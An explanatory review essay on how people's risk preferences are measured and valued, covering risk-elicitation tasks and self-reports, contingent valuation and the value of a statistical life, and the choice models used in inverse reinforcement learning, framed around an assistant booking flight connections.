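Noise therefore explains a large part of the disagreement between paid lists, but much less of that between choices and statements. Across the 16 pairings of a paid method with a question, the average correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.26. Even two measures with a correlation of 0.39 share just 15% of their variance.

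The correction probably removes too little, because it counts only errors that differ between the two versions. If someone misreads both versions of a list in the same way, the correction treats the misreading as part of their attitude to risk. Such errors may well occur. When Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, had 97 students practice with dice, those who made mistakes while practicing a list were more likely to become more cautious on it. The same mistakes had no such effect in a simpler, single-choice task.

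The pattern also appears in other samples. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled data on 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17. It was 0.41 between two self-reports and about 0.1 or lower between measures of different types.

They also estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. It was about 0.6 for self-reports and for records of risky activities, but only 0.25 for behavioral tasks. Yet reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how closely pairs of measures agreed. Whether both measures were about the same domain explained 11%, and whether both were of the same type explained 7.5%. So noise in the tasks doesn't seem to be the main reason they agree poorly with the other measures.

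### Which measures match what people do?

When measures of risk preference disagree, one way to choose between them is to see which better matches how people behave. Bokern and colleagues compared the measures with seven behaviors. They used government records of participants' savings, investments, debt and self-employment, and asked how closely participants had followed advice on distancing and handwashing during the pandemic. Each self-report question about risk had a statistically significant link to at least six of the behaviors, and each paid method to at most three.

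For example, 30% of the households owned stocks or bonds. With the correction for error, people who were one standard deviation more willing to take financial risks were 11 percentage points more likely to own them. For the paid methods, the difference was only 1 or 2 points and could have been due to chance.

The self-reports have an advantage in this comparison, though. The records date from January 2020, a few months before the survey, so a woman may have called herself a risk taker because she already ran her own business. Frey and colleagues think people answer such questions by recalling episodes from their lives. If so, the answers partly summarize past behavior, and it is unsurprising that they match it.

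How well people understand the task also matters. Bokern and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 1,114 people who made no detectable errors and gave the instructions the highest clarity rating. In this group, those who scored one standard deviation higher on the list resembling Holt and Laury's were 10 points more likely to own investments, compared with 13 points for the financial question. Bokern and colleagues conclude that understanding changes little overall. This seems right for savings and debt. For investments, however, the gap between the list and the question nearly closed, though the smaller sample makes the estimate imprecise.

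Earlier results were less favorable to self-reports. Bokern and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Charness and colleagues tested 1,122 Dutch people and found that no measure, paid or self-reported, was significantly linked to any of six financial and occupational behaviors. Those behaviors were self-reported, so noisier data might explain the difference. Schneider and Sutter (*Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, 2026) call the overall picture "often puzzling". They add measures of prudence and temperance, which depend on the third and fourth derivatives of the utility function. The single number $r$ can't represent these separately from risk aversion.

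### Variation that people know about

People whose choices differ between methods may not be making mistakes. In an experiment in Innsbruck, 198 students completed four paid tasks in random order. They compared a lottery with a series of sure amounts, filled in a version of Holt and Laury's list, and picked one of six 50-50 lotteries. They also collected boxes worth €0.50 each, knowing that one of the 100 held a "bomb" that would wipe out their earnings.

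Each student's choice in each task implied a range for $r$. On average, a student's ranges overlapped for only 2.8 of the 6 pairs of tasks, roughly what would happen if a different student had completed each task. The average estimate of $r$ varied from 0.39 for the six lotteries to 0.84 for the sure amounts.

After each task, the students rated how risky their choice had been. On average, they gave higher ratings in the tasks where they had taken more risk. The experimenters argued that if the students had one fixed attitude to risk and had strayed from it without noticing, they would have rated all their choices about equally risky. Because the students seemed to know they were taking more risk in some tasks than in others, the experimenters concluded that the variation shouldn't simply count as inconsistency. Students who were better with numbers, or who understood the tasks better, were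 no more consistent than the others.

This is a fair objection to treating every difference between methods as an error, but people can notice a risk without having a good reason for taking it. The experimenters checked one possible reason, that students saw some tasks as gambling and others as investing or insurance. Students who put two tasks in the same category were no more consistent between them. The ratings show that students were aware of the differences on average, but not that any of them would defend those differences. An assistant that saw a user take more risk in one setting than another also wouldn't know whether the user would defend the difference.

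### From one domain to another

Answers to the Dutch questions suggest that people's self-reported attitudes to risk are fairly strongly correlated across domains. After the correction for error, willingness to take financial risks had a correlation of 0.71 with willingness to take career risks and 0.70 with willingness to take health risks. But the average ratings differed, at 5.6 for career, 4.3 for finances and 3.3 for health in the first session. A user who takes more risks with money than most people do probably also takes more with health, but could still be much more careful with health than with money.

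The questions also worked best in their own domains. The career question had the strongest link to self-employment, and the health question had the strongest link to ignoring advice on distancing. In *Individual Risk Attitudes*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2011) had asked the same kind of questions in a large representative survey of Germans and had given paid lottery choices to a separate representative group. They found that the general question was related to the paid choices and was the best all-round predictor of holding stocks, occupation and smoking. But in an earlier version (2005), they reported that the question about the matching context was usually the best predictor of any particular behavior.

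These links are similar in size in the two countries. Bokern and colleagues report that in Germany, people one standard deviation more willing to take financial risks were 34% more likely to invest in stocks. In the Netherlands, they were 37% more likely to invest in stocks or bonds. People one standard deviation more willing to take career risks were 43% more likely to be self-employed in Germany and 34% more likely in the Netherlands.

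Psychologists often use a longer questionnaire, the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale, in which people rate how likely they would be to do various risky things. In *Beyond money*, Reeck, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues (2022) gave 304 adults a 40-item version covering investing, gambling, health and safety, ethics, social life and recreation. The same adults also made 120 choices between a sure payment of $3 to $7 and a gamble. A model with a general attitude to risk fitted the questionnaire answers much better than one with six separate domains, though neither fitted well. The general attitude also predicted how much extra people needed to accept a gamble, and did so better than their attitude to investing.

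This seems to conflict with the German finding that the matching question predicts best. But small gambles in a laboratory aren't much like investing, and an estimate based on all 40 answers is probably less noisy than one based on a few. For a decision that fits none of the six domains, such as whether to book a tight connection, the general attitude may be the safer guide.

Differences between domains can also come from beliefs about how dangerous each activity is. Reeck and colleagues imagine a skydiver who is saving for retirement. She may think skydiving is fairly safe because she has done it often and knows the safety checks. In that case, her hobby is weak evidence that she wants a risky pension.

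Insurance records let researchers study risk preferences without questionnaires. *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?* (Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum, 2011) studied the deductibles that households chose for their car and home insurance. A deductible is the part of each loss that the household pays itself. Suppose a household has a 10% chance of a claim and can pay $40 more a year to lower its deductible from $500 to $250. The lower deductible saves it $25 a year on average, so a household that pays the $40 appears to be risk averse, and a utility model can convert the choice into a range for $r$. The researchers tested whether the same risk aversion could explain a household's choices for both car and home insurance. They rejected this hypothesis, and many households seemed more cautious about their homes than about their cars.

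The test assumes that households maximize expected utility and know their own chances of a claim. A family that overestimates the risk of a burst pipe would look cautious even if it was only misinformed. Barseghyan and colleagues report that the result held under several alternative assumptions, but deductible choices alone can't fully rule out such mistaken beliefs as an explanation.

In *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) asked the easier question of whether people who take more risk than their coworkers in one domain also do so in others. They studied 12,752 employees of the aluminum company Alcoa, most of whose benefit options were new in 2004. The employees chose health, drug, dental, short-term disability and long-term disability insurance, and decided how much of their retirement contributions to put in nearly risk-free funds. Within each domain,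 the options differed almost only in financial risk, so an employee's feelings about a particular doctor, for example, didn't affect the choice.

Employees' choices were positively correlated across all these domains. An employee's other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice about four times as well as detailed demographic information did. The link between insurance and retirement investments was much weaker, although it was stronger among employees who were older, better paid or apparently more financially sophisticated. In a simple model, just over 30% of employees made six choices that were all consistent with one level of risk aversion. This test was lenient because the model allowed employees as a group to be more cautious in one domain than in another.

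These results are compatible with the rejection by Barseghyan and colleagues. A household can be more cautious about its home than its car and still be more cautious than its neighbors about both. An assistant could therefore use a person's behavior in one domain to guess how cautious they are relative to other people in another, but it shouldn't assume the same value of $r$ in both.

Even the ranking of people by how much risk they take may not hold when the stakes are very different. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018), in *Different Contexts*, compared households' deductibles in three kinds of property insurance with their coverage limits in two kinds of liability insurance. The ranking was stable between contexts with similar stakes, but not between those with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit didn't seem to explain the change.

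None of these studies measured how people feel about delays or missed connections. The closest measures, in Basel and Berlin, were of risk taking in traffic, where the danger is an accident. If the size of the stakes matters as much for travel as it does for insurance, a traveler's choice of dental plan might predict whether they would risk a tight connection better than their retirement investments would, but this is only a guess.

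## Can people say what a reduction in risk is worth to them?

Most people can name a price for a reduction in risk, but the price often depends very little on how large the reduction is. This limits what an assistant can learn from a price, which would otherwise be one of the most useful things a user could tell it. If a traveler would pay $60 to lower the chance of missing a flight from 10% to 5%, the assistant can compare that amount with the difference in fares when deciding whether to book a tight connection. A self-rating of 7 out of 10 for willingness to take risks wouldn't settle that decision.

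Economists have asked questions of this kind for about half a century. Their main method is contingent valuation, a survey in which they describe something with no market price, such as a cleaner river or a safer road, and ask people what they would pay for it. Because of an oil spill, much of the debate about whether the answers mean anything has been about the environment.

### Putting a price on an oil spill

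In March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska. Fishing crews and hotels could work out their losses from market prices. But many Americans who would never visit the sound valued it too. Economists call this passive-use value, and it hardly affects what people buy.

*Contingent Valuation* (Carson, 2012) cites an estimate of $4 million for the recreation lost in the sound, but a contingent valuation study by Carson and his colleagues for the state of Alaska estimated that the American public would pay about $3 billion to avoid another such spill. Alaska shared the study with Exxon, and they settled for about that amount, including roughly $1 billion for damage to natural resources.

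In the same year, a federal appeals court held that governments could recover lost passive-use value if they could measure it reliably. Congress then passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required federal rules for assessing the damage from spills. The reliability of survey answers had become a legal question. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write the rules, asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow for advice.

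Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, set strict conditions for surveys that ask people what preventing damage is worth to them. Interviewers should question a random sample of the population, preferably face to face. They should describe the damage and a program that would prevent it, and remind people of similar places that are unharmed and of other things they could do with the money. They should then ask people to vote for or against the program at a stated cost, with the option not to vote, and ask the reasons for their votes. Where a design choice was unclear, the panel preferred the option that would give the lower value.

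The panel also put the burden of proof on the survey's designers. It would consider a survey unreliable if, for example, many people refused to take part, respondents didn't understand the task, or their answers didn't depend enough on the size of the damage. A survey that met the conditions could be "reliable enough to be the starting point" for a court's assessment of damages.

### Do people pay more for more?

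The condition about the size of the damage reflected odd results like those of Desvousges and colleagues, who had asked people what they would pay to keep migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. Some respondents read that the program would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000, and others 200,000. On average, people offered as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, so the amount per bird was a hundred times higher for the smaller number.

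Diamond and Hausman (1994) call this the embedding effect, in which people offer similar amounts for things that, in theory, should be worth different amounts to them. Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*, concluded that respondents often have no stable preference to report and are making up their answers on the spot. Arrow and Solow's panel also raised the possibility that people are expressing the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause.

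Carson replies that the bird survey was a poor test. The survey also told respondents what share of all the birds was at risk, and the shares were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%". Someone who cared about whether the population survived could reasonably treat these as the same. When Hanemann repeated the survey with shares of 1% and 10%, people offered significantly more to prevent the larger loss. Carson had also counted 30 earlier comparisons in which payments differed significantly with the amount of the good. In two large surveys, on DDT deposits off Los Angeles and a conservation zone in Australia, people said they would pay almost twice as much for the larger program.

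The U.S. government commissioned an even more careful survey after BP's Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010. Its designers spent more than three years developing the questionnaire, and interviewers questioned 3,656 adults in person. Respondents voted on a program, paid for by a one-time tax on their household, that would prevent the damage from another such spill. Each person saw one of five tax amounts and one of two descriptions of the damage. The shorter description covered oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. The longer one added dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

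| One-time tax | Voted for, shorter list of damage | Voted for, longer list of damage |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52.2% | 57.7% |
| $65 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| $135 | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| $265 | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| $435 | 24.2% | 28.1% |

Support fell as the tax rose, and it was higher for the longer list at every tax level. The designers used the votes to calculate a lower bound on the average amount a household would pay. They counted someone who would accept a $65 tax but not a $135 one, for example, as willing to pay only $65. The lower bound was $136 per household for the shorter list and $153 for the longer one. Multiplied by about 113 million households, the higher figure comes to $17.2 billion.

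So people's answers do sometimes depend on how much they would get. But the difference here is only about 12%, and the critics want a stricter test. Hausman imagines asking one group what they would pay to save Prince William Sound. He would tell a second group that this sound is already safe and ask what they would pay to save a fictitious Prince Andrew Sound. A third group would value the two sounds together. The first two payments should add up to the third, but Hausman expects them to add up to much more. Carson objects that such a test asks people to imagine that they already have the first good and have paid for it. He also points to an experiment in which students failed this kind of test with coffee and pizza.

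The coffee and pizza results suggest that the problem isn't limited to surveys, but they don't make the survey answers more coherent. Both sides are still arguing about the test. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) disputed Hausman's review in *From Hopeless to Curious* but didn't treat the matter as settled, and Whitehead (2024) was still exchanging criticisms with Desvousges and two coauthors about a 2015 adding-up study.

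### Does it matter that nobody has to pay?

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would choose or pay and what they actually choose or pay. Arrow and colleagues discuss an experiment on keeping enough water in two Montana rivers where rare fish spawn. Researchers asked some people whether they would donate to this cause and gave others the chance to donate on the spot. More people offered money when the donation was hypothetical, but those who offered money offered similar amounts in both groups. In a study of strawberries, survey answers overstated the quantity people would buy at a given price by as much as 50%. Arrow and colleagues concluded that people tend to overstate what they would pay for both private and public goods.

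Carson accepts that purely hypothetical questions have this effect, and cites a review in which the median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35. But he argues that a good survey isn't purely hypothetical. If respondents believe their answers may influence the government, and that they will have to pay if the program goes ahead, they have no reason to lie when answering a single yes-or-no question. This doesn't hold for donations, because someone who wants the fish protected can gain by promising money so that the appeal goes ahead, and then leaving others to pay.

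As evidence, Carson cites his comparison of survey results with estimates from behavior, such as how far people travel to go fishing or how much more they pay for a house near a park. Across 616 comparisons, the survey estimate averaged 0.89 times the behavioral one. This suggests that surveys don't generally overstate values by a large amount, but the behavioral estimates also rest on assumptions, and Carson found signs of selective publication. The published ratios tended to be either close to one or very large, as if researchers had been looking for one of those results.

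Carson had worked for the government in the Exxon Valdez case, and Exxon had sponsored much of the early critical research. These ties are a reason for some caution about both sides' summaries, though the individual results don't depend on who paid for them.

### Paying for safety and giving it up

Suppose a traveler with a tight connection would pay at most $60 to change to a safer one. If the same traveler were already booked on the safer connection, they might want $150 to give it up. Surveys often find this gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept. Hausman lists it as one of three long-standing problems with the survey method, along with hypothetical bias and embedding.

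Carson replies that theory predicts a gap between what people would pay for something and the compensation they would demand to give it up. People can't pay more than they have, but they can demand any amount of compensation, so standard theory allows a wide gap when they can't buy a close substitute for what they lose. Prospect theory also predicts a gap, because it treats giving something up as a loss and gives losses more weight than equal gains. Carson also cites a review that found gaps of similar size in surveys and in market-based tests.

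These replies explain the gap but don't settle which figure to use. Arrow and colleagues considered compensation the correct measure for damage that had already happened, but recommended asking what people would pay because the answers are lower and more believable. An assistant can't always choose the lower figure, because understating what a traveler would pay for safety leads to missed flights, just as overstating it leads to expensive tickets.

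### Halving the risk reduction

Nobody knows how much more people should pay to protect dolphins as well as birds, but theory implies that if a small reduction in a person's own risk of death is halved, it should be worth about half as much to them.

To see why, let $p$ be a person's chance of dying this year, $u(w)$ the utility of having wealth $w$ and surviving, and $v(w)$ the utility of dying and leaving $w$ to others. The most the person would pay for a reduction of $\Delta$ is the amount $c$ that leaves expected utility unchanged:

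$$(1-p+\Delta)\,u(w-c)+(p-\Delta)\,v(w-c)=(1-p)\,u(w)+p\,v(w)$$

If $\Delta$ and $c$ are small, this is approximately

$$c\approx\Delta\cdot\frac{u(w)-v(w)}{(1-p)\,u'(w)+p\,v'(w)}$$

The fraction doesn't depend on $\Delta$, so the payment is proportional to the reduction. (The same fraction applies to a small increase in risk, so for small enough changes the theory also leaves almost no room for a gap between payment and acceptance.)

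Economists divide the amount people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying by the size of the reduction, and call the result the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $500 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $5 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value is $5 million. This figure describes how people trade money against small risks, and doesn't mean that anyone would accept $5 million to die.

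To calculate the value from a survey, a researcher divides the payment by the reduction in risk. If the payment stays flat when the reduction halves, the calculated value doubles:

| | Payment for 2 in 10,000 | Payment for 1 in 10,000 | Value of a statistical life, from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional answers | $1,000 | $500 | $5 million and $5 million |
| Flat answers | $1,000 | $1,000 | $5 million and $10 million |

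The amount people say they would pay often rises only slightly with the size of the risk reduction. Krupnick and colleagues give an example in a workshop volume, *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (Hsu, 1999). Hammitt and Graham asked people about air bags and found that respondents would pay only 23% more for a reduction in risk twice as large. When the starting risks were higher, respondents would pay just 6% more for a reduction one and a half times as large. In the first comparison, the smaller reduction gives a value of a statistical life 63% higher than the larger one does.

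Some respondents seem to have had trouble with the numbers. In Hammitt and Graham's survey, 32% didn't know that 5 in 100,000 is less than 1 in 10,000. But understanding the numbers may not be enough. Krupnick and colleagues point out that people who wear seat belts to avoid injury have little idea how much the belt lowers their risk, and that many precautions, such as a better diet, don't have a price. In an earlier British survey about a bus trip, people's payments for reductions of 1 and 7 in 100,000 didn't differ significantly.

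Discussion didn't solve the problem either. For *On the Contingent Valuation of Safety and the Safety of Contingent Valuation* (1998), Beattie, Covey and colleagues let people discuss the main ideas in focus groups before their interviews and gave them ample opportunity to change their answers. The answers still didn't properly reflect the size of the safety improvement, and they still depended on how the questions were framed. Beattie and colleagues concluded that these results cast serious doubt on values of safety from conventional surveys.

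Pictures worked better. Corso, Hammitt and Graham mailed a visual aid to most of the 1,104 Americans in their study, then asked everyone by telephone what they would pay for a side-impact air bag. The air bag would lower the yearly risk of dying in a crash from 2.0 to 1.5 in 10,000 for some people and from 2.5 to 1.5 in 10,000 for others, so the second group's reduction was twice as large. The median payments below are calculated from the preliminary estimates in Hsu's volume.

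| Visual aid | Median payment, smaller reduction | Median payment, larger reduction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $233 | $256 | 1.10 |
| Ladder of risks, linear scale | $279 | $383 | 1.37 |
| Ladder of risks, logarithmic scale | $207 | $342 | 1.65 |
| Page of 25,000 dots | $159 | $306 | 1.92 |

With the dots, people's payments nearly doubled. The final version, *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction* (Corso, Hammitt and Graham, 2001), reports that payments depended on the size of the reduction with all three aids, and were consistent with being proportional to it with the dots and the logarithmic ladder. However, each group had fewer than 300 people. A rough calculation from the preliminary data puts the difference between the ratios for the dots and for no aid just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

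Probability weighting can't explain the flat answers. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, the decision weights for these two air bags imply that the larger reduction is worth about 1.9 times as much as the smaller one. Among people who saw no picture, the ratio was well below that. It seems unlikely that they really valued the two reductions almost equally, since seeing a sheet of dots changed the answers so much.

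### Are wages a better guide?

Economists can also estimate the value of a statistical life without asking anyone. If two jobs differ only in that one kills an extra 1 in 10,000 workers a year and pays $500 a year more, the extra pay implies a value of $5 million. In practice, researchers compare many jobs and adjust for other differences between jobs and workers.

The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency relied mainly on such studies in the 1990s. According to Hsu's volume, it used 26 estimates, most of them from occupational risks, with a central value of $5.8 million and a range of $0.7 million to $16.3 million in 1997 dollars. According to a review that Carson cites, survey estimates are smaller than wage estimates but of the same order of magnitude.

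This agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If people would pay about $500 for any small reduction in risk, asking about a reduction of 1 in 10,000 gives a value of $5 million, and asking about 1 in 100,000 gives $50 million. Krupnick and colleagues themselves note that researchers can help ensure a reasonable-looking result by choosing the size of the reduction.

The wage figures also assume that workers know how dangerous their jobs are. Suppose the workers in the riskier job think it adds 2 in 10,000 to their chance of dying, when it really adds 1. They accepted $500 for what they believed was twice the risk, so their own trade-off implies $2.5 million instead of $5 million. If they don't know the job is more dangerous, the $500 must be compensation for something else. Workers may learn about danger from accidents they see or hear about, without putting a number on it. But they probably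 don't know their risks precisely, given how many survey respondents couldn't tell which of two stated risks was smaller.

Even accurate wage figures might not suit a particular user, because they are averages across many workers, mostly men of prime working age who face an immediate risk of accidental death. An assistant could use them as a first guess about people in general, but it would still have to ask about the individual user.

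### Asking a user about risk

Holt and Laury's lottery experiment suggests that an assistant can't simply correct for the bias in hypothetical answers, because the bias doesn't always run in the same direction. Multiplying the prizes by twenty made people more cautious only if they were going to be paid, so they seemed more willing to take risks when the large prizes were imaginary.

The difference was about one safe choice out of ten, which is substantial. Under constant relative risk aversion, a person who makes five safe choices values an even chance of $100 or nothing the same as a sure amount between $31 and $44. For a person who makes six, that amount is between $11 and $31.

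In contingent valuation, by contrast, people tend to overstate what they would pay. If they also do this when the question is about safety, they will look more cautious than they are. A user's answers to hypothetical questions could therefore be wrong in either direction, depending on whether the assistant asks about gambles or prices.

An assistant has one advantage over a survey because it can offer people a real choice. It can show the traveler two itineraries, with their fares and their chances of a missed connection, and book the one the traveler picks. This meets Carson's main conditions, because the answer decides which itinerary is booked and the traveler pays the fare. The traveler also can't leave others to pay, as someone who promises a donation can.

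The assistant should also show chances in a form that people can compare. Krupnick and colleagues found that giving all risks the same denominator avoids much of the difficulty with fractions, so "5 in 100 against 10 in 100" is probably better than "1 in 20 against 1 in 10". A picture may help too, and a hundred dots are enough to show chances this large. Travelers may well handle these chances better than survey respondents handle a few chances in 10,000, but we can't learn that from surveys about deadly risks.

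An assistant can easily check whether a person values risk consistently by asking about reductions of two sizes. If a traveler would pay $60 to lower the chance of a missed flight from 10% to 5%, that implies avoiding one missed flight is worth $1,200 to them. If they would also pay $60 to lower it from 10% to 7.5%, the same calculation gives $2,400. The assistant then has good evidence that the traveler dislikes the risk, but no single price to use in its calculations.

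The order in which a traveler sees two connections can also affect the answer. A traveler who sees the safe connection first may think of the tight one as giving up safety for a discount, while one who sees the tight connection first may think of the safe one as an extra to pay for. If travelers, too, demand more to give up safety than they would pay to gain it, the first traveler will seem more cautious, even if both would have given the same answer after seeing the connections in the same order.

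## What does inverse reinforcement learning assume about the person it watches?

Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume that people's mistakes are random and that people value an uncertain outcome by its average reward. Evidence on gambles conflicts with both assumptions. Some wrong assumptions do little harm, but a learner that doesn't account for attitudes to risk can misclassify a cautious, consistent person as someone who chooses at random.

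### From reward to behavior and back

Researchers usually describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process. It has states, such as waiting at a gate with 40 minutes until the next flight, and actions that the person can take in each state. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function $R(s,a)$ scores how good it is to take action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The optimal policy has the highest expected total reward:

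$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and looks for a good policy. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Ng and Russell studied the reverse problem of inferring a person's reward function from their policy or a record of their behavior. The answer is ambiguous even if the person never makes a mistake. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior because it makes every policy optimal.

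Less obvious ambiguities matter more in practice. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions can produce identical behavior in one environment and different behavior in another. Both might fit a traveler's bookings equally well but lead to different flight recommendations once a hub airport becomes less punctual.

The methods can still be useful. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips on Google Maps and improved its routes by 16% to 24%. But a route planner can recommend a popular road without information about why people like it, while an assistant that faces an unfamiliar risk needs more information about the reasons for people's choices.

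### Three models of the chooser

Inferring reward from behavior requires a model of how people choose. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) lists three standard models.

The simplest assumption is that the person always acts optimally. This is rarely realistic, and under it a single careless booking would rule out the person's true reward function.

Under the second model, Boltzmann rationality, people can take any action but take better ones more often. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected total reward from taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. The probability of choosing $a$ is

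$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Machine-learning researchers call this formula the softmax. The number $\beta$ measures how sensitive the person is to differences in value. At $\beta=0$ every action is equally likely, and when $\beta$ is large, the person almost always takes the best action.

In the third model, maximum causal entropy, the person maximizes reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The result is again a softmax, but $Q$ now accounts for randomness in the person's own later choices. For a single choice with no later steps, the two softmax models are identical. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest why the third model might suit people who know they make mistakes. Someone may choose a direct train over a slightly faster route with several connections because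 a mistake on the faster route would have worse consequences.

That can look like caution, but the model doesn't include any attitude to risk. According to Rawat and Rust, an early version from 2008 was biased toward risk seeking because its bonus also counted randomness in the world, which the person doesn't control.

Economists have long used the softmax under the name multinomial logit. Suppose a person values each option at $Q$ plus a random amount $\varepsilon$ that only they can see, and always takes the option with the higher total. If these amounts are independent and follow a skewed bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, with scale $\sigma$, then the difference between two of them follows a logistic curve. The probability of choosing A over B is therefore

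$$P(A)=P(\varepsilon_B-\varepsilon_A<Q_A-Q_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(Q_A-Q_B)/\sigma}}$$

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with $\beta=1/\sigma$. Rawat and Rust show that the equivalence also holds for sequences of choices, where the maximum-entropy model gives the same probabilities as the economists' dynamic logit.

Economists usually interpret $\varepsilon$ as a real reason that the observer can't see. A traveler who takes the worse-looking flight one time in ten may be meeting a friend at the layover. But in the Boltzmann model, the same choice is a mistake. The data look identical, but an assistant should respect the choice in the first case and perhaps correct it in the second.

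Asking people to compare options doesn't avoid the assumption. The usual method of training language models on human comparisons relies on the Bradley–Terry model (Xing, 2026, *Attention Limited Reward Learning*). This model is the softmax for two options, so the probability of preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference in reward.

### Ten cautious choices

These models, when they allow for mistakes, all treat them as noise around the right answer. A Boltzmann-rational person errs more often when the options are close in value, but never chooses the worse option more often than the better one. In every model, the person values an uncertain outcome by its average reward. Skalse and Abate observe in their 2024 paper that most work in the field assumes people are risk neutral, although they often aren't.

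Suppose someone can have a sure $40 or an even chance of $100 or nothing, and takes the $40 ten times out of ten. A learner uses the Boltzmann model with dollars as the reward and a sensitivity of 0.2 per dollar. The gamble is worth $50 on average, so the model gives each cautious choice a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{0.2(50-40)}}\approx 0.12$$

The learner can try to improve the fit by adjusting the sensitivity. But a higher sensitivity makes the cautious choice even less likely, since that choice counts as a mistake under the model. The best fit is a sensitivity of zero, which amounts to assuming the person chooses at random.

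| Model of the chooser | Chance of each cautious choice | Chance of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Values dollars, sensitivity 0.2 | 0.12 | 6 in 10 billion |
| Values dollars, sensitivity 0 | 0.50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Square-root utility, sensitivity 2 | 0.93 | 1 in 2 |

With square-root utility, the $40 is worth 6.3 and the gamble is worth 5, so the cautious choice is better and the person made no mistakes.

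Adding choices of a different kind may not help. Suppose the same person also chooses a sure $50 over a sure $40 all ten times. The chosen option is $10 better on average in this set and $10 worse in the first, so the two sets cancel out for the risk-neutral learner. The best fit is still a sensitivity of zero, even though the twenty choices are clearly not random.

If the learner instead keeps the sensitivity fixed and adjusts the reward, it may attribute caution to a preference for something else. In Clatterbuck and colleagues' example, a traveler chooses between a longer and a shorter layover with the same average travel time. If she always takes the longer one, a risk-neutral learner whose reward function includes layover length would infer that she enjoys long layovers. It might then book her one even on a route where she couldn't miss a connection.

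A more flexible reward function solves part of the problem. If the learner can assign $100 less than twice the reward of $50, then average reward becomes expected utility, and the ten cautious choices are consistent with maximizing it. This still can't account for the common-ratio effect, which no utility function fits. The model also adds up rewards step by step, which causes problems with sequences. A traveler may mind one four-hour delay more than two separate two-hour delays, but unless the state keeps a running total, the reward for each delay can't depend on earlier ones. Some newer learners estimate the person's attitude to risk along with the reward.

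### Which wrong assumptions are harmless?

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters which errors spoil the result. Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper gives precise answers for the three standard models. Let $R^*$ be the person's true reward function and $g$ the process that really turns it into behavior. The learner believes that the process is $f$. With unlimited data, it ends up with some reward function $\hat R$ that would explain the behavior if $f$ were right:

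$$f(\hat R)=g(R^*)$$

The model $f$ is robust to $g$ if every such $\hat R$ is equivalent to $R^*$. The definition also requires that $f$ could have produced the behavior, and that the learner would succeed if $f$ were correct. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires both reward functions to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

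| Learner's model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann rational | Any chooser who can take every action but takes the best ones most often | Wrong sensitivity only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Wrong weight on randomness only |

So the exact shape of the noise hardly matters if we only want the best action. A wrong sensitivity is harmless even under the stronger standard because it only rescales the reward. If a person is twice as sensitive as the learner assumes, the inferred rewards all come out twice as large and stay in the same order. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same argument for people whose choices are more or less random than assumed.

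With limited data, it can matter whether the learner overestimates or underestimates the person's sensitivity. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) paired four real sensitivities with four assumed ones in small simulated worlds. Slightly underestimating the sensitivity worked better than overestimating it, especially when there was little behavior to learn from. This seems sensible, because a learner that expects few mistakes will treat each one as stronger evidence of the person's preferences than it is.

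Risk aversion is not one of the harmless errors if the reward is in dollars. The cautious person most often takes the sure $40, although the gamble is the best action under the model.

Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong transition probabilities. The result about transition probabilities is a problem for learning about risk, because people act on the chances they believe they face. As with wages for dangerous jobs, an observer can mistake a wrong belief for a strong preference. If a traveler thinks she has a 30% chance of missing a tight connection, but the true chance is 10%, a learner that assumes she knows the true chance infers that a missed connection is three times as bad for her as it really is.

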